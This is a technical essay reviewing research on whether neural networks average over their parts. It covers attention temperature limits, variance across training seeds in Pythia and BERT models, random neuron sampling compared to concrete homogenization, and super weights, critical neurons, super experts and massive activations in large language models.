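Koubbi and colleagues state that their assumption of independent weights holds strictly only at the start of training, because training creates correlations between layers. They do not compare their limit with trained models, but they suggest that transformers with the same weights in every layer reasonably approximate trained deep ones. The theorem doesn't establish this, since it requires independent weights, and the trained ReLU networks of Cohen and colleagues depended on differences between their layers.

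Fedorov and colleagues take a first step beyond random initialization with their second model, which combines a random update of size ε/√L in every layer with a consistent one of size 1/L, of the kind that training might produce. For two tokens and a simplified form of attention, the outcome depends on the size of the random update. The tokens always merge if ε² is below 2e^(−β) and always end up opposite if it is above, so at β = 2 the boundary is ε = 0.52.

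They also trained a vision transformer with 128 attention layers on CIFAR-10 images, five times for each of two initializations. Starting each layer with an independent random value matrix led to better accuracy than starting every layer with the identity matrix. This shows that the initial weights matter for training, but it doesn't test whether the limit describes the trained network. The two initializations also differ in more than randomness, since an identity matrix passes on the attention average unchanged. Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026) develop a mathematical framework for gradient-based training in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*.

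In attention, training affects the assumption that keys are draws from one distribution, roughly independent of each other. Many trained models have attention sinks, for example, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever their content. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, avoid such assumptions by working with any given list of scores. If N(s) is the number of keys whose score is within s of the highest, the critical value of β is

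Λ = the maximum of log N(s)/s over all s > 0

When one key's score exceeds every other score by 1, N jumps to n at s = 1, and Λ is log n, as in the table. The difference between the two largest weights goes to zero if β is much smaller than Λ, and the top key's weight goes to 1 if β is much larger.

Hayase and Karakida measured Λ in two trained language models and fitted it with a power of log n. For Qwen-7B-Chat, the exponent was about 2.3 in texts of 16,384 tokens and about 1.75 in texts of 32,768. When they varied β directly, perplexity was lowest when β grew with exponents of 2.5 and 2.0. For a small GPT model with 124 million parameters, Λ grew with exponents between 0.5 and 0.7, and the values of β the model learned in training grew with exponents of 0.35 to 0.46. Because the estimates from Λ and β come from different measurements, their agreement is decent evidence that Λ locates the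 threshold in trained models. But evidently no universal law describes how the threshold grows with text length.

The fits also cover short ranges. For the GPT model they run from 64 to 1,024 tokens, over which (log n)^0.54 and n^0.1, the law for uniform keys in 21 dimensions, both grow by 32%. The measured exponents therefore can't rule out the kind of growth Bruno and colleagues predict. The exponents are also averages over all layers and heads, so some heads may average over the text while others select single tokens. Hayase and Karakida take the scores as given and leave open how architecture, data and training produce them.

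## Random samples of neurons and repeated training runs

A researcher can pick random groups of neurons from one trained network to check whether a few neurons represent the whole layer, much as a laboratory drills many small cores out of one concrete slab. The researcher can also train the same network many times with different seeds, which is like casting many slabs from one recipe and testing each one. This checks whether one network represents all the networks that the same recipe could produce. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the training data.

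### Ergodicity

Suppose a concrete recipe has a mean stiffness of 30 GPa. Cores from the same slab vary with a standard deviation of 3 GPa, and slabs also vary by 3 GPa, because the water content changes from day to day. If an engineer uses n cores from one slab to estimate the mean for the recipe, the typical error is

√(σ_slab² + σ_core²/n)

With 100 cores from one slab, this is √(9 + 0.09), or 3.01 GPa. With one core from each of 100 slabs, it is √(18/100), or 0.42 GPa. Drilling more cores from the same slab barely reduces the figure, because they all contain the same day's water.

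The theory of random homogenization excludes this problem by assumption. It treats a specimen as one draw from an ensemble, the collection of all specimens the recipe could produce. The ensemble must be stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same at every location, and ergodic, meaning that the average over one very large specimen equals the average over the ensemble. *Bias in the representative volume element method* (2022) describes ergodicity as a loss of correlation over large distances. *Symmetries in stochastic homogenization and adjustments for the RVE method* (2025) explains that ergodicity allows a spatial average over a single specimen to replace an average over many.

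*Homogenization of random elliptic systems with an application to Maxwell's equations* (2014) gives a simple example of a stationary medium that is not ergodic. A property of the medium takes a random value in each specimen but is constant within it, so measurements anywhere in one specimen give the same number.

In a layer of neurons, symmetry takes the place of stationarity. The neurons normally start as draws from one distribution and training treats them alike, so no neuron is special in advance. For example, the channel that carries an extreme activation can change with the random seed. Ergodicity would also require that no random choice affects the whole network at once. This matters because training a large language model is so expensive that developers rarely repeat it, and they can usually only sample neurons from a single trained network.

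### Small samples of a layer

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Nanda, Speicher and colleagues took random samples of neurons from trained image networks, mostly from the second-to-last layer. For each sample, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses only weighted sums of the sampled activations, to sort images from a new dataset. They then compared its accuracy with that of a probe trained on the whole layer.

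Nanda and colleagues tested random samples of neurons from this layer in a ResNet50, where it has 2,048 neurons. A random 20% of them gave an accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 5% of the full layer's. Accuracy hardly varied between the five samples drawn at each size, so the useful information was spread over many neurons rather than confined to a few that a sample might miss. They call this property diffused redundancy.

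The table gives the share of the layer that a probe needed to reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, Pets has 37, CIFAR-100 has 100 and Flowers has 102.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 | Pets | CIFAR-100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 20% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
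| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |

For CIFAR-10, these shares all amount to between 100 and 210 neurons, although the widest layer is more than ten times as wide as the narrowest. Similarly, the size of a representative volume element does not depend on the size of the structure. For Flowers, the number of neurons ranges from about 190 to 1,640. In ResNet50, it is eight times as large for Flowers as for CIFAR-10, much as Kanit and colleagues needed more grains for the shear modulus of a composite than for its composition. These figures are rough because Nanda and colleagues tested only a few sample sizes.

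When k was above about 20% of a layer's neurons, a probe on k random neurons did about as well as a probe on the first k principal components, the directions in which the layer's activations vary most. A large enough random sample evidently captures most of the variation that k numbers can capture. This requires a wide layer. In a ResNet50 with only eight neurons in its second-to-last layer, the probe needed more than 90% of them.

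Networks trained on a larger dataset, or on images altered to mislead them, had more redundancy. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made almost no difference, although one might expect it to spread information more evenly.

As Nanda and colleagues used fewer neurons, accuracy fell much more in a few classes than in the others. A sample that is large enough to maintain mean accuracy can therefore be too small to maintain accuracy in the worst class.

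All of these networks process images. Nanda and colleagues mention a 2020 study of two language models, where Fahim Dalvi and colleagues also got good results from a small part of the neurons. The study shows that many neurons are redundant, but because they selected useful neurons from all layers, it doesn't show that a random sample is representative.

### Why a probe is a weak test

A probe learns new weights for the sampled neurons, whereas the network's later layers keep their existing weights. Suppose 1,000 neurons each carry the same signal plus some independent noise, and the next layer takes their mean. Setting 800 of them to zero leaves the next layer with only a fifth of the signal. A probe trained on the remaining 200 can make its weights five times larger and recover the full signal, with only about 2.2 times as much noise as before. The probe therefore shows that the remaining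 neurons carry the information, but doesn't show whether the network could still use it.

Probes can also miss a dominant neuron. If each sample contains 10% of a layer, any given neuron has a 59% chance of being absent from all five samples. Even when a sample includes it, the probe may classify images accurately without using it. The neuron might be essential for the calculations in later layers but carry little information about whether the image shows a cat or a dog.

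A stronger test removes the other neurons from the running network and measures its output without retraining. Researchers identify super weights through targeted removals of this kind. Nanda and colleagues studied the second-to-last layer of an image network, which is followed only by the final classifier, so their results provide little evidence about how removals would affect a long chain of later layers.

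### Fifty language models from five recipes

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) extended the Pythia models to ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, to find out how much the random seed matters for small language models. The seed determined the starting weights and how the text was divided into batches, while the training settings and the source text, about 300 billion tokens, stayed the same.

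At each size, final accuracy on multiple-choice tasks was generally similar across seeds. Probes also found similar amounts of grammatical information in the models' activations. Van der Wal and colleagues classed a run as an outlier if its accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the mean of the ten runs of its size. On the four tasks where all models did better than chance, the only outliers among the fifty runs were seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model. The criterion is not very sensitive, because if two of ten runs are equally bad and the other eight are identical, neither bad run is more than two standard deviations from the mean.

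Both outliers had sudden spikes in their training loss. Their weight statistics, such as overall size and variance, diverged from those of the other runs long before their accuracy fell. A disturbance like this affects the whole network, so measuring more of its neurons would give a more precise description of that network but not of a typical run.

Runs with similar accuracy also gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

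κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

At the end of training, κ between seeds was about 0.5 on two sets of science questions. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so this κ means two runs give the same answer about 62% of the time. Accuracy averages over many questions, so it can be stable across seeds even when individual answers vary.

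### One hundred BERT models

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT model on MNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

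All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new questions of the same kind. Every model answered the same 6,526 of the 9,815 questions correctly and the same 526 incorrectly. On average, any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the questions. The BERT models started from nearly identical weights, which at least partly explains why they agreed much more than the Pythia runs did.

McCoy and colleagues then used a harder test, HANS, which checks whether a model relies on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This usually works on MNLI, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On sentence pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Random guessing would give 50%, so most of the models relied on the shortcut to some extent.

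According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers examined the same 100 models and found that those that used grammar and those that used the shortcut lay in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Small random differences early in training may therefore send a model into one basin or the other.

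### The relative variance between seeds

The relative variance is the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. McCoy and colleagues round the standard deviation on MNLI to zero, but since the scores range from 83.6% to 84.8%, it could be as high as 0.6 points. Van der Wal and colleagues identified five training phases from statistics of the weights, and the table also includes the training step at which Pythia models entered the fourth. Their figures for the 410-million-parameter model leave out the two outliers.

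| Observable | Mean | Standard deviation | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, accuracy on MNLI | 84% | At most 0.6 points | At most 0.00005 |
| BERT, all HANS sentences where the word-overlap shortcut fails | 28% | 12 points | 0.18 |
| BERT, swapped subject and object | 19% | 17 points | 0.80 |
| Pythia-160M, start of fourth phase | Step 61,000 | 1,500 steps | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-410M, start of fourth phase | Step 73,000 | 20,900 steps | 0.08 |

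For the same 100 BERT models, the relative variance of accuracy is more than 10,000 times larger on swapped sentences than on MNLI. Part of this difference comes from the low mean accuracy on swapped sentences, so its size depends on whether the observable is accuracy or error rate. For error rates, the relative variance is 0.044 on swapped sentences and at most 0.0014 on MNLI, a ratio of at least about 30.

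Some of the variance between seeds can come from the test, because two equally good models will get different questions right. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this effect from real differences between models, using 1,000 training runs each of BERT-base and the larger BERT-large on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation between runs was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. The estimated values with unlimited test questions were 0.21 and 2.08 points. Real differences therefore account for about 7% of the variance for BERT-base and 86% for BERT-large.

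A small relative variance at one size does not prove self-averaging, because the variance might not shrink in larger networks. BERT-large varied more than BERT-base, and the largest Pythia model varied more than the next largest. These comparisons cover only a few sizes, and unstable training may explain them, but they show that larger networks are not necessarily more reproducible.

### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

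If a fraction p of runs acquires an ability completely and the rest not at all, the relative variance of the score is (1 − p)/p. It is 1 when half the runs succeed, 0.11 when 90% do and 0.01 when 99% do, so it is small only when nearly every run succeeds. For p = 0.5 the mean score is 50%, although each run scores either 0 or 100%.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern in several tasks. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds per network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, failures and successes. The proportion of successful runs rose gradually with network size, but a researcher who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden jump just because the next run happened to succeed.

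They also tested larger language models. To save compute, they didn't train these from scratch but replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models with random weights and retrained the whole model 80 times. The training text was 10% questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Some runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0% and the others scored 25% or more, while all runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or more. Since guessing gives 25%, the split mainly reflects whether a run had learned to answer in the required format, and less how much it knew.

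In a third task, small models learned to turn statements into questions from training examples that fit two different grammatical rules. With three layers, the scores formed a single cluster around 70%. With six layers, most runs followed the correct rule and scored 100%, but some followed the wrong one and scored 0%. This is the opposite of the MMLU result, where the split disappeared in a larger model.

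A pass mark or all-or-nothing scoring can create artificial clusters, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with the loss on the test questions, which varies continuously. The clusters remained for both MMLU and grammar. By contrast, the distribution of training loss across 80 seeds had a single smooth peak.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies when abilities appear, using ten seeds for each of the five Pythia sizes. One task was to complete a string of tokens that had occurred earlier in the text. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing still depended on the seed. Ten successes out of ten do not guarantee that every run will succeed, because even if 26%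 of runs failed, a sample of ten would have a 5% chance of including no failures.

To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could do the task and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it, leaving the rest of that model unchanged. Inserting the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. This is stronger evidence than a probe would give, because the unchanged parts of the network had to use the new patterns. The ability depended on several heads together, including one that attended to the previous token and one that found the earlier copy.

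### Which behaviors self-average

Baherwani and colleagues cite a theory by Eric Michaud and colleagues in which a network's smooth overall performance is the sum of many skills, each learned abruptly. Suppose a run has a 90% chance of learning each of 10,000 equally important skills, independently of the others. The relative variance across runs is 0.11 for any one skill. But the share of skills that a run learns averages 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points and a relative variance of about 0.00001.

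This explains why training loss and accuracy on a broad test are the best candidates for self-averaging. The answer to a particular question, the step at which an ability appears, and the score on a test of one grammatical rule each depend on only a few skills, so they are poor candidates.

A test with many questions can still depend on a single skill. The HANS score for word overlap is the mean over five kinds of sentence, whose standard deviations between runs are 17, 18, 14, 15 and 1 points. The mean would have a standard deviation of about 6 points if the five scores varied independently, and 13 if they always rose and fell together. The measured value is 12, so a model that relies on word overlap for one kind of sentence usually relies on it for the others too. Adding more sentences of these kinds would make each model's score more precise, but the standard deviation between models would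 still be about 12 points.

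## Super weights in large language models

A researcher who removes random weights from a language model will almost never hit a super weight, so finding one takes a targeted search. Llama-7B has about 6.7 billion weights, and a random sample of 7,000 has a one-in-a-million chance of including any particular one.

### One weight in Llama-7B

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set weights of Llama-7B to zero and tested the model without retraining it. They measured its perplexity on two text datasets, WikiText-2 and C4, and its accuracy on seven zero-shot tasks, which a model has to solve without worked examples.

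| Change to Llama-7B | Mean accuracy | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 | 764 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Super weight set to zero, extreme activation restored | 50.1% | 721 | 476 |

Removing the super weight made the model produce gibberish and raised its loss on WikiText-2, the logarithm of the perplexity, by 5.36. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights together raised the loss by only 0.07, about 77 times less. Some of these weights were larger than the super weight, so size alone does not identify it.

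Yu and colleagues describe the remaining accuracy as guessing, which is nearly right. Random answers would score about 29% on average over the seven tasks. Accuracy fell most on LAMBADA, from 73.5% to 0.5%, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage.

Small errors spread over all the weights do far less harm. Engineers often round a model's numbers to save memory, a technique called quantization. When Yu and colleagues rounded the weights and activations of Llama-7B to 8 bits, perplexity on WikiText-2 rose only from 5.68 to 5.83, presumably because most of the rounding errors cancel. Extreme activations caused part of this increase, since one huge value widens the range that the available levels have to cover and leaves coarser steps for ordinary values. When the researchers set that value aside before rounding and restored it afterwards, perplexity fell to 5.74.

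### One product that dominates a sum

The super weight of Llama-7B is in an early feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. This layer first computes 11,008 intermediate numbers for the token. A matrix called the down projection then combines them into 4,096 outputs, one for each channel of the residual stream. Output j is

yⱼ = Σₖ Wⱼₖ xₖ

where xₖ is intermediate number k and Wⱼₖ is a weight. Ordinarily each of the 11,008 products contributes little. But at one token, the intermediate number x₇₀₀₃ is exceptionally large, and the weight that connects it to channel 3,968 is large too. Their product dominates the sum.

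Suppose the weight is 20 times its typical size and the input is 500 times its typical size. Their product is then as large as 10,000 typical products. If the other 11,007 products have random signs, they add up to only about 105 typical products. A weight 40 times the typical size with a typical input would contribute only as much as 40 typical products. So a super weight doesn't have to be the largest weight, and a histogram of the weights would not reveal it.

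Yu and colleagues found that removing the super weight reduced the extreme output by 75%. If the original output is 1, the dominant product is therefore 0.75 and all the others add up to 0.25. As long as the others do not cancel one another, their squares add up to at most 0.25², so the dominance share is at least

D = 0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 90%

If the other products have random signs, D is also typically about 90%. It would be lower only if those products included large terms that happened to cancel. With 11,008 equal terms, D would be 0.009%. Feller's condition, that no term keeps a fixed share of the variance as the number of terms grows, is therefore not a useful assumption for this sum.

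The layer is wide enough for its sums to average, and most of them may well do so. The exception is an extreme activation in one channel at one token, which affects the rest of the network because later layers add to the residual stream rather than replacing it. Yu and colleagues call this a super activation and report that it keeps the same size and position through the rest of the model, whatever the prompt. It is an example of a massive activation, an entry hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical one. Changes to training or architecture can prevent massive activations from forming.

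### The shift toward stopwords

Yu and colleagues averaged output probabilities over 500 LAMBADA prompts and found that removing the super weight made stopwords (very common words and punctuation marks) more likely and words with more specific meanings less likely. In Llama-7B, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of a period rose fivefold, and that of a comma rose tenfold. After the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

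Yu and colleagues tested how much of the damage came from the extreme activation by removing the super weight but restoring the activation in the layer where it first appears. Mean accuracy rose from 35% to about 50%, recovering about 42% of the lost accuracy.

That figure probably overstates the recovery. On two of the seven tasks, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the published scores after restoration match the original scores to the second decimal place, which would be an odd coincidence and might be a copying error. On the other five tasks, the recovery is only about 31%. Perplexity on WikiText-2 was still 721 after restoration, a recovery of about 10% when measured by loss.

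So most of the loss has another cause. The super weight also multiplies the intermediate number at every other token. Those products are smaller, but they all go into the same channel, and restoring one activation doesn't replace them. Yu and colleagues cite this influence on other tokens as a reason for the experiment but do not measure it separately.

When super weights were multiplied by factors between 0 and 3, some factors above 1 slightly improved accuracy. In Llama-7B, the largest gain was on WinoGrande, from 70.0% to 71.1%, while accuracy on some other tasks stayed the same or fell. Choosing the best of several factors would produce small gains by chance, so these gains are weak evidence that the trained value is too low.

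### How to find super weights

The product in the sum is large only if both factors are large, so a search must look for two spikes. Yu and colleagues run a single prompt through the model and record the largest input and output of every down projection. In layer 2 of Llama-7B (counting from 0), the input spikes at position 7,003 and the output at position 3,968. The super weight is the matrix entry that connects these positions. Yu and colleagues then set this weight to zero and repeat the search until the extreme activations have mostly disappeared.

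| Model | Super weights | Layers | Channels they feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-13B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-30B | 3 | 3 and 10 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| OLMo-7B | 4 | 1, 2, 7 and 24 | 1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 2 and 4 | 3 |

No tested model has more than six super weights. Most are in early layers, though one in OLMo-7B is in layer 24. In every model except Phi-3-mini, all of the model's super weights feed the same channel, so their effects add up there. The six in Phi-3-mini connect one large input in each of two layers to the same three channels.

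Yu and colleagues also examined versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B that were further trained to follow instructions. The super weights were in the same places as in the base models, so they evidently form during the original training on text.

### Small groups of critical neurons

A search that removes one component at a time can miss components that compensate for each other. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest group of neurons whose joint removal makes a model collapse. They added random noise to the vectors representing the input text 100 times and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed. Then they switched off neurons cumulatively, starting from the top of the ranking, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

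They tested 21 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and needed between 3 and 45 neurons. Most of these were outputs of down projections in the first or last few layers. Switching off three neurons raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-72B on the text collection WikiText-103 from 10 to about 22,000.

Gemma-7B's perplexity rose from 10 to 6 × 10²¹, a rise of 20 orders of magnitude that the paper's summary seems to attribute to a much larger model with 72 billion parameters. If Gemma gave every token the same probability, its perplexity would equal the size of its vocabulary, about 256,000. The damaged Gemma did far worse than that because it gave almost all the probability to wrong tokens.

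At the other extreme, Qin and colleagues had to switch off 45 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B to raise its perplexity from 7 to about 100, past their threshold of a tenfold increase. When they raised the threshold to a hundredfold increase, switching off 1,000 neurons was not enough. Models of similar size and design can evidently differ a great deal in how much they depend on a few components.

As controls, Qin and colleagues removed up to 1,000 neurons from each of three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. Perplexity rose only modestly, whether they chose the neurons at random, by the size of their activations or by the gradient of the perplexity. In smaller models, they also removed the highest-ranked neurons from the earlier matrices of the feed-forward layers. Removing 1,000 of them raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B from 13 to 498, so these neurons matter too, but far less individually.

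In two small models, Qin and colleagues tested every subset of the four critical neurons. For Llama-3.2-1B, the results were:

| Neurons switched off | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.7 |
| Any three | 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

A researcher who switched off these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, because each can do the group's job without the others. Small effects from removing components one at a time therefore don't show that a model averages over them.

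### Super experts

Many recent language models are mixture-of-experts models. Each feed-forward layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. This could make the model less dependent on any one part, because most experts are inactive for most tokens.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, nevertheless found a few experts that each of four models depended on. They call an expert a super expert if it meets three conditions:

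- It is in a layer where massive activations form.
- Its largest output is in the top 0.5% of all experts.
- That output is more than a tenth of the largest output of any expert.

They then made the models skip these experts. The mathematics scores in the table are for GSM8K, a set of school problems, except DeepSeek-R1's, which are for the harder MATH-500.

| Model | Super experts | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Mathematics score |
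|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 90% → 42% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 38% → 10% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 57% → 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33 → 5.18 | 98% → 4% |

Removing the same number of random experts made almost no difference, even when Su and colleagues chose them from the same layers. Large outputs alone did not make an expert important. Removing three experts with extreme outputs from the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71.

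The measured damage also depends on the choice of observable. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose by only 56%, but its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 79% to zero. Perplexity averages over tokens, while a long solution can fail because of one bad step. If one token in 1,000 caused an error that the model couldn't correct, a solution of 10,000 tokens would have less than a 0.01% chance of being right. Su and colleagues report that the damaged models usually repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

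The sizes of the largest outputs have a very heavy-tailed distribution. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the top four values are 744, 540, 430 and 63.5, and the first three account for at least three quarters of the sum of squares over all 6,144 experts. For three of the models, Su and colleagues fitted a power law x^(−α) to the probability of exceeding x and found α below 2. If that law continued without limit, the variance would be infinite, as it is for the weights that Favaro and colleagues considered, whose largest terms remain a non-negligible share of the sum at infinite width. A real model has a finite number of experts, so the fit describes the values within that model and doesn't show what would happen in larger ones.

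Su and colleagues identified one super weight in each of the three super experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and all three feed channel 940. Setting only these three weights to zero made the model repeat itself.

### Tests on newer models

Later models may depend less on single weights. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post on the Ceramic AI company blog, Wesel (2025) applied a version of Yu and colleagues' search to several open mixture-of-experts models. All had activation spikes and candidate super weights, but only Qwen3 stopped writing coherent text when Wesel set the candidates to zero. Its three super weights were in the three experts that Su and colleagues had found.

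Wesel also found that a single prompt could be misleading, since some spikes appeared with the prompt from Yu and colleagues' demonstration but not in the average over 100 varied prompts. In some models, spikes remained at either the input or the output of a down projection after the candidates were gone. The search requires spikes at both, so it could not trace these to a weight. Their source might be elsewhere in the network. The search could also miss a group of weights that compensate for one another.

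Wesel's proposed explanation is a difference in how the models apply the penalty that makes a router distribute tokens evenly among experts. Most of the tested models apply it to small batches of text, whereas Qwen3 applies it to the whole training batch, which allows experts to specialize more. Wesel acknowledges that testing this would require expensive training runs.

The evidence that newer models are more robust comes only from tests on single weights in a few models. DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, still lost nearly all its mathematical ability when Su and colleagues removed ten of its experts. None of these tests included a model released after 2025.

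None of the four studies includes a closed model. The experiments require access to a model's weights and activations, so outsiders can't repeat them on closed models. These results therefore don't show whether the most capable commercial models have super weights.

### Necessity and control

Removing a component shows whether the model can work without it, but not whether the component determines the content of the output. The extreme activation in Llama-7B is the same for every prompt, so it can't carry the information that leads the model to answer "Paris" to one question and "Jupiter" to another. The super weight's smaller products at other tokens vary with the text and could have some influence on content.

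Apple, where most of Yu's team worked, suggests in its summary of the research that super weights play a critical role in determining which meaningful words a model produces. The experiments show only that a model without its super weight can no longer give meaningful words enough probability, not that the weight selects among them.

Some knowledge also survives the damage. Wesel tested Qwen3 on 570 multiple-choice questions from MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters. Without its super weights, the model still did better than chance, although it could only write nonsense. Qin and colleagues report scores of exactly zero on seven benchmarks for their damaged models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. But for multiple-choice questions, their scoring required a readable answer, and random guessing would have scored above zero. A zero on these questions therefore shows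 that a model can't write a readable answer, but not that it has lost the knowledge.

Researchers also disagree about what super weights do. Su and colleagues suspect that they help a model recognize where a text should end, because damaged models keep writing until they reach the limit. But Wesel found that Qwen3 without its super weights, at ordinary settings, often ended its message immediately, and that the probability of the end-of-message token had risen. The experiments used different prompts and settings, so both observations may be correct, but they do not support a single explanation.

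Part of the damage may arise because later layers receive inputs unlike those they received in training. If so, a small adjustment might repair the model without restoring the super weight. An independent researcher tried this informally on OLMo-1B. Setting one of its two super weights to zero raised perplexity on a sample of WikiText-2 from 17.4 to 2,884. The researcher then kept all the existing weights fixed and trained only a correction to the row of the down projection that contained the super weight. After 400 training steps on a laptop, perplexity fell to 25.2, reversing about 93% of the increase in loss.

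The correction was spread over dozens of entries rather than only restoring the missing weight, and performance fell considerably when the researcher kept only the 16 largest entries. Its direction also had little in common with that of the original row (cosine similarity 0.13, where 1 means identical directions). At least in this model, many moderate terms can therefore perform most of the function of one dominant term, so the architecture did not require the concentration in a single weight that training had produced.

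The repair was spread across the matrix's inputs but confined to one row, so all the new terms went into channel 1,764, as the super weight's product had. Unlike the restored activation in Llama-7B, the correction acted on every token, which may be why it recovered so much more of the loss. The experiment covers one weight in one small model, and the repaired model's perplexity was still 45% higher than the original's.

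## Massive activations under changed training, architecture and coordinates

The repair of OLMo-1B replaced one dominant weight with many moderate ones, but they all still fed a single channel. Most large language models have a few such channels, which carry massive activations at some tokens. Several groups have trained models with far smaller extreme activations by changing the normalization, the attention layers or the training method, so the extreme values depend at least partly on these choices. They also depend on the choice of axes for the activation vector.

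### How one layer creates a massive activation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tracked the largest entries of the residual stream in Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They treat the attention and feed-forward halves of each layer as separate blocks. One or two early blocks add enormous values to a few channels of a few tokens. Later blocks add 100 to 1,000 times less to these channels, so the values persist through most of the network. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel them by adding nearly the same values with the opposite sign.

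In Llama-2-7B, the jump happens in the fourth block, the feed-forward half of the second layer. In Llama-2-13B, it happens in the eighth block, in the fourth layer. Yu and colleagues found the super weights of both models in these same layers.

To get each intermediate number, a feed-forward layer in these models multiplies two weighted sums of its input h, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function. For tokens with massive activations, that function changes almost nothing, so intermediate number i is approximately

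(gᵢ · h)(uᵢ · h)

where gᵢ and uᵢ are rows of two weight matrices. In the blocks that create massive activations, some of these pairs of rows point in almost the same direction s, so the product grows with (s · h)². If s has length 1, and normalization has given h a length of √d, where d is the number of channels, then

(s · h)² = d cos²θ

where θ is the angle between s and h. With d = 4,096, this is 4,096 for a perfectly aligned token and about 1 on average for a randomly oriented one. A few unusually large entries of the down projection pass the result on to a few channels. These channels all respond to the same direction, so they become large together and keep nearly fixed ratios to one another.

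In each of seven models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary set off this amplification when they come first in a text. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layer applies the same matrix to it in every text, which turns its vector toward s. Periods and line breaks can have the same effect because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces the process in Llama-2 to a single neuron, number 7,890 in layer 1 (counting from 0). Its outgoing weights are heavy-tailed and feed a few channels, such as 2,533. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*) also located the whole jump in one layer of Qwen3-4B. They found that the normalization step before the feed-forward half contributes to the jump because its adjustable scaling factors amplify the first token more than the others.

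Massive activations also occur outside language models and in networks without attention. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds them in image transformers, in a simple residual network for handwritten digits and in ResNet18, where they grow gradually from layer to layer. In networks without residual connections, they still formed in early layers but hardly reached later ones.

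### From a huge entry to an attention sink

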